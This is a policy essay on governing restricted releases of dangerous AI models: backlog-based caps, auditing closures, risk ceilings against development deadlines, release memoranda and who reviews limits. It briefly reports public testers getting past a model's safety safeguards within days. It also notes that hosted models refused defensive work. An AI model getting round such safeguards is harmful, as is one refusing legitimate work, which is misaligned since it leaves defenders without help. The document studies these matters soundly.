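The cap is tightened after one bad review but loosened only after two good ones, because a backlog takes much longer to clear than to build up. Since figures can arrive late, the reviewers could also be allowed to tighten the cap between meetings. Any such change would lapse after 30 days unless they confirmed it.

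#### Making the rule harder to cheat

Maintainers should count a flaw as closed only when they have released a fix or an outside checker has rejected the report. An auditor can then check a random sample of closures. If one closure in ten is false, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one false closure. Two indicators are also harder to manipulate than one, since closing reports unread would not reduce the number of hospitals under attack.

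A condition that lifts a limit once substitutes are available has to name the ability they must match. For example, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits but failed most long attack scenarios. This would have been a good reason to end a limit on exploit writing, but not one on autonomous attacks. After lifting a limit, the developer could still cap how fast users send reports to maintainers, who would still have a backlog.

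The rule would work badly for pandemic pathogens, because the first serious incident could be the catastrophe. Tests of the safeguards would have to replace the count of incidents, but tests can make safeguards look stronger than they are. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test requests. When its makers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A lifting condition for biology should therefore require a long public challenge as well as private testing.

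### When a ceiling and a deadline conflict

A regulator can also promise too much when setting a limit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a regulator who slows AI development and promises that the monthly risk of losing control of AI will stay below a ceiling, and that the limit will delay no advance by more than 12 months. The regulator sets this deadline because a rival could otherwise overtake.

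Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody knows. If the final model's risk without protection is h and the ceiling is c, the time needed is at least:

T = ln(h/c)/(ag)

Here g is the fastest rate at which research is expected to reduce the risk, and a is the actual productivity of research as a share of what the regulator expected. In Gan's scenario, the final model is about 57 times too dangerous and g is 0.236 a month. If research is as productive as expected (a = 1), the work takes at least 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available. But if a is below about 0.57, the work takes more than 30 months and no plan can keep both promises.

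Gan also describes a plan that works as long as a is at least 0.69. The company spends a year only on safety research, then repeats its normal development path while putting all its spare computing power into safety. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If a is between 0.57 and 0.69, it is not known whether any plan works. The figures come from judgements that the AI Futures Project offered as examples, so they are useful mainly for showing how the conflict arises.

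The same conflict arises for release limits, with repairs in place of safety research. In early November 2026, about 4,460 of the flaws reported under Project Glasswing had no known patch. Suppose Anthropic had promised to keep its limit until the backlog fell to 400, but for no more than another 26 weeks. Maintainers would have had to clear about 305 flaws a week, 156 to reduce the backlog and 149 to keep up with new ones, which is 13 times their actual pace. A developer can do this calculation before it announces a limit, and if it doubts it can keep both promises, it should say in advance which one it will drop.

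Gan compares a ceiling on risk with rules that fix how a company divides its computing power. Under the ceiling, the risk is fixed but the delay can vary, growing from 12 months to 25 if safety research is half as productive as expected. Under the other rules, the dates stay the same and the risk varies instead. Similarly, if a release date is fixed, users know how long they will wait but not how much harm will follow. A limit on the backlog makes the harm predictable but leaves the wait uncertain. A fixed date therefore suits models whose misuse is tolerable, while a fixed level of harm is better for more dangerous ones.

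### Commey's release memorandum

Reviewers can't judge whether a limit still makes sense unless they know why somebody imposed it. Commey proposes that every release decision come with a memorandum covering:

- the period that the decision is meant to cover
- the groups it affects, such as skilled attackers, opportunistic attackers and excluded defenders
- each group's chance of having the ability during that period, with the limit and without it
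- the evidence for how much harm or protection each group would produce with it
- the events that would reopen the decision

Commey lists four such events: the release of new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protections. Any of them should trigger a review, even before the next generation of models arrives. For example, GLM-5.3's release would have reopened the decision on Mythos Preview in August 2026.

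The list doesn't specify what the review should decide. If defenders have failed to install the promised patches, one reviewer may conclude that they need more time and another that more time won't help. The memorandum should set a rule for this in advance, perhaps by allowing one extension and requiring evidence of faster patching for a second.

To write the conditions, a developer would have to estimate three things that Commey says nobody has measured: how long skilled attackers need to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into protection, and how much harm opportunistic attackers would do with a public model. Writing the estimates down would show how much is guesswork, and reviewers could later compare them with what happened.

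### Who decides and who checks

A developer's own interests can make its limits too strict or too loose. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue and keeps users dependent, so a company may restrict a model for longer than the public interest requires. But a company that wants its model to become the industry standard may release it too early.

Alaga and Schuett consider several parties that could decide when a pause should end, including each developer, the developers together, an outside auditor and a regulator. A joint decision by competitors could break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett see most promise in one auditor that tests every participating company's models, because it would apply the same standard to all of them, but they recognise that companies may not want to give one auditor so much power.

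The AI Futures Project would instead average the estimates of several outside assessors, giving each assessor the same weight for every company. It warns that companies will press the assessors to find their models safe, and that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Published numerical levels offer some protection against both, since anyone can see whether a decision followed from the figures.

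It therefore seems best to split the work. For the monthly rule, maintainers and incident responders could supply the figures, an auditor could check samples, and outside testers could look for substitutes. The developer would then apply the rule if it chose the limit itself, and a government would apply it if it imposed the limit. Whoever departs from the rule should have to publish a reason. Somebody will still have discretion, which is unavoidable when new models can do things that the rule's writers did not foresee.

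US policy on gain-of-function research has moved slowly towards separating the funding of experiments from decisions about which ones need stricter review. Under the earlier system, agencies such as NIH did both. Reason reports that biosafety advocates wanted oversight to be independent of the department that pays for the work. The 2026 policy sends potentially dangerous proposals to an independent body that serves the whole government, according to Mondaq.

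### Estimating what would have happened without the limit

The monthly rule produces plenty of data, but comparing the months before and after each change would give a biased estimate of the change's effect. Reviewers loosen the cap when the figures are unusually good, so the figures will tend to get worse afterwards even if loosening does nothing. A lottery could avoid this bias by giving half of the waiting organisations wider access three months before the rest, so that the two groups can be compared over the same period.

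Such a trial needs many organisations if it relies on real attacks. Suppose 5% of organisations suffer a serious break-in every six months and early access halves that rate. The developer would need about 900 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Project Glasswing had only about 200 members. Measuring how fast each group installs patches, or hiring testers to attack both groups, would give a clearer answer with fewer organisations.

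If a lottery is unacceptable, evaluators can compare organisations that narrowly meet an admission rule with those that narrowly miss it. Anthropic requires some small testing firms to have a business registration at least a year old. A firm that registered 11 months ago is probably much like one that registered 13 months ago, except that it can't get in. But few firms will be that close to the cutoff, and the result may not apply to hospitals.

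Evaluators also have to check whether total break-ins fell across both groups. Suppose 200 organisations with early access and 200 similar ones without it each suffered 40 break-ins in the quarter before the limit. In the next quarter, the first group has 30 and the second has 50. The total is still 80, so the gap of 20 doesn't show that early access reduced break-ins overall. It may have protected its members only by pushing attackers towards easier targets. The gap can also understate the benefit, because a patch that one member finds protects everyone who installs it, including organisations without early access.

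These comparisons don't measure how many attacks the limit prevented by keeping the model from attackers, because a lottery can't assign attackers to groups. The best evidence on that probably comes from investigating incidents to learn which model the attackers used and whether a restricted one would have let them do more. Before imposing a limit, a developer could also ask independent forecasters how many serious incidents they expect with and without it. Only the forecast for the option the developer chooses can be checked, but forecasters who get many of those right deserve more trust on the forecasts that can't be checked.

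Applying these conditions requires records kept from the start of the limit. Commey wants them to cover who received access, how long protections took to deploy, how often hosted models refused defensive work, when substitutes appeared, and how much it cost to remove safeguards. Without these records, no one could tell whether privileged access had given defenders a real head start or had never protected anyone.
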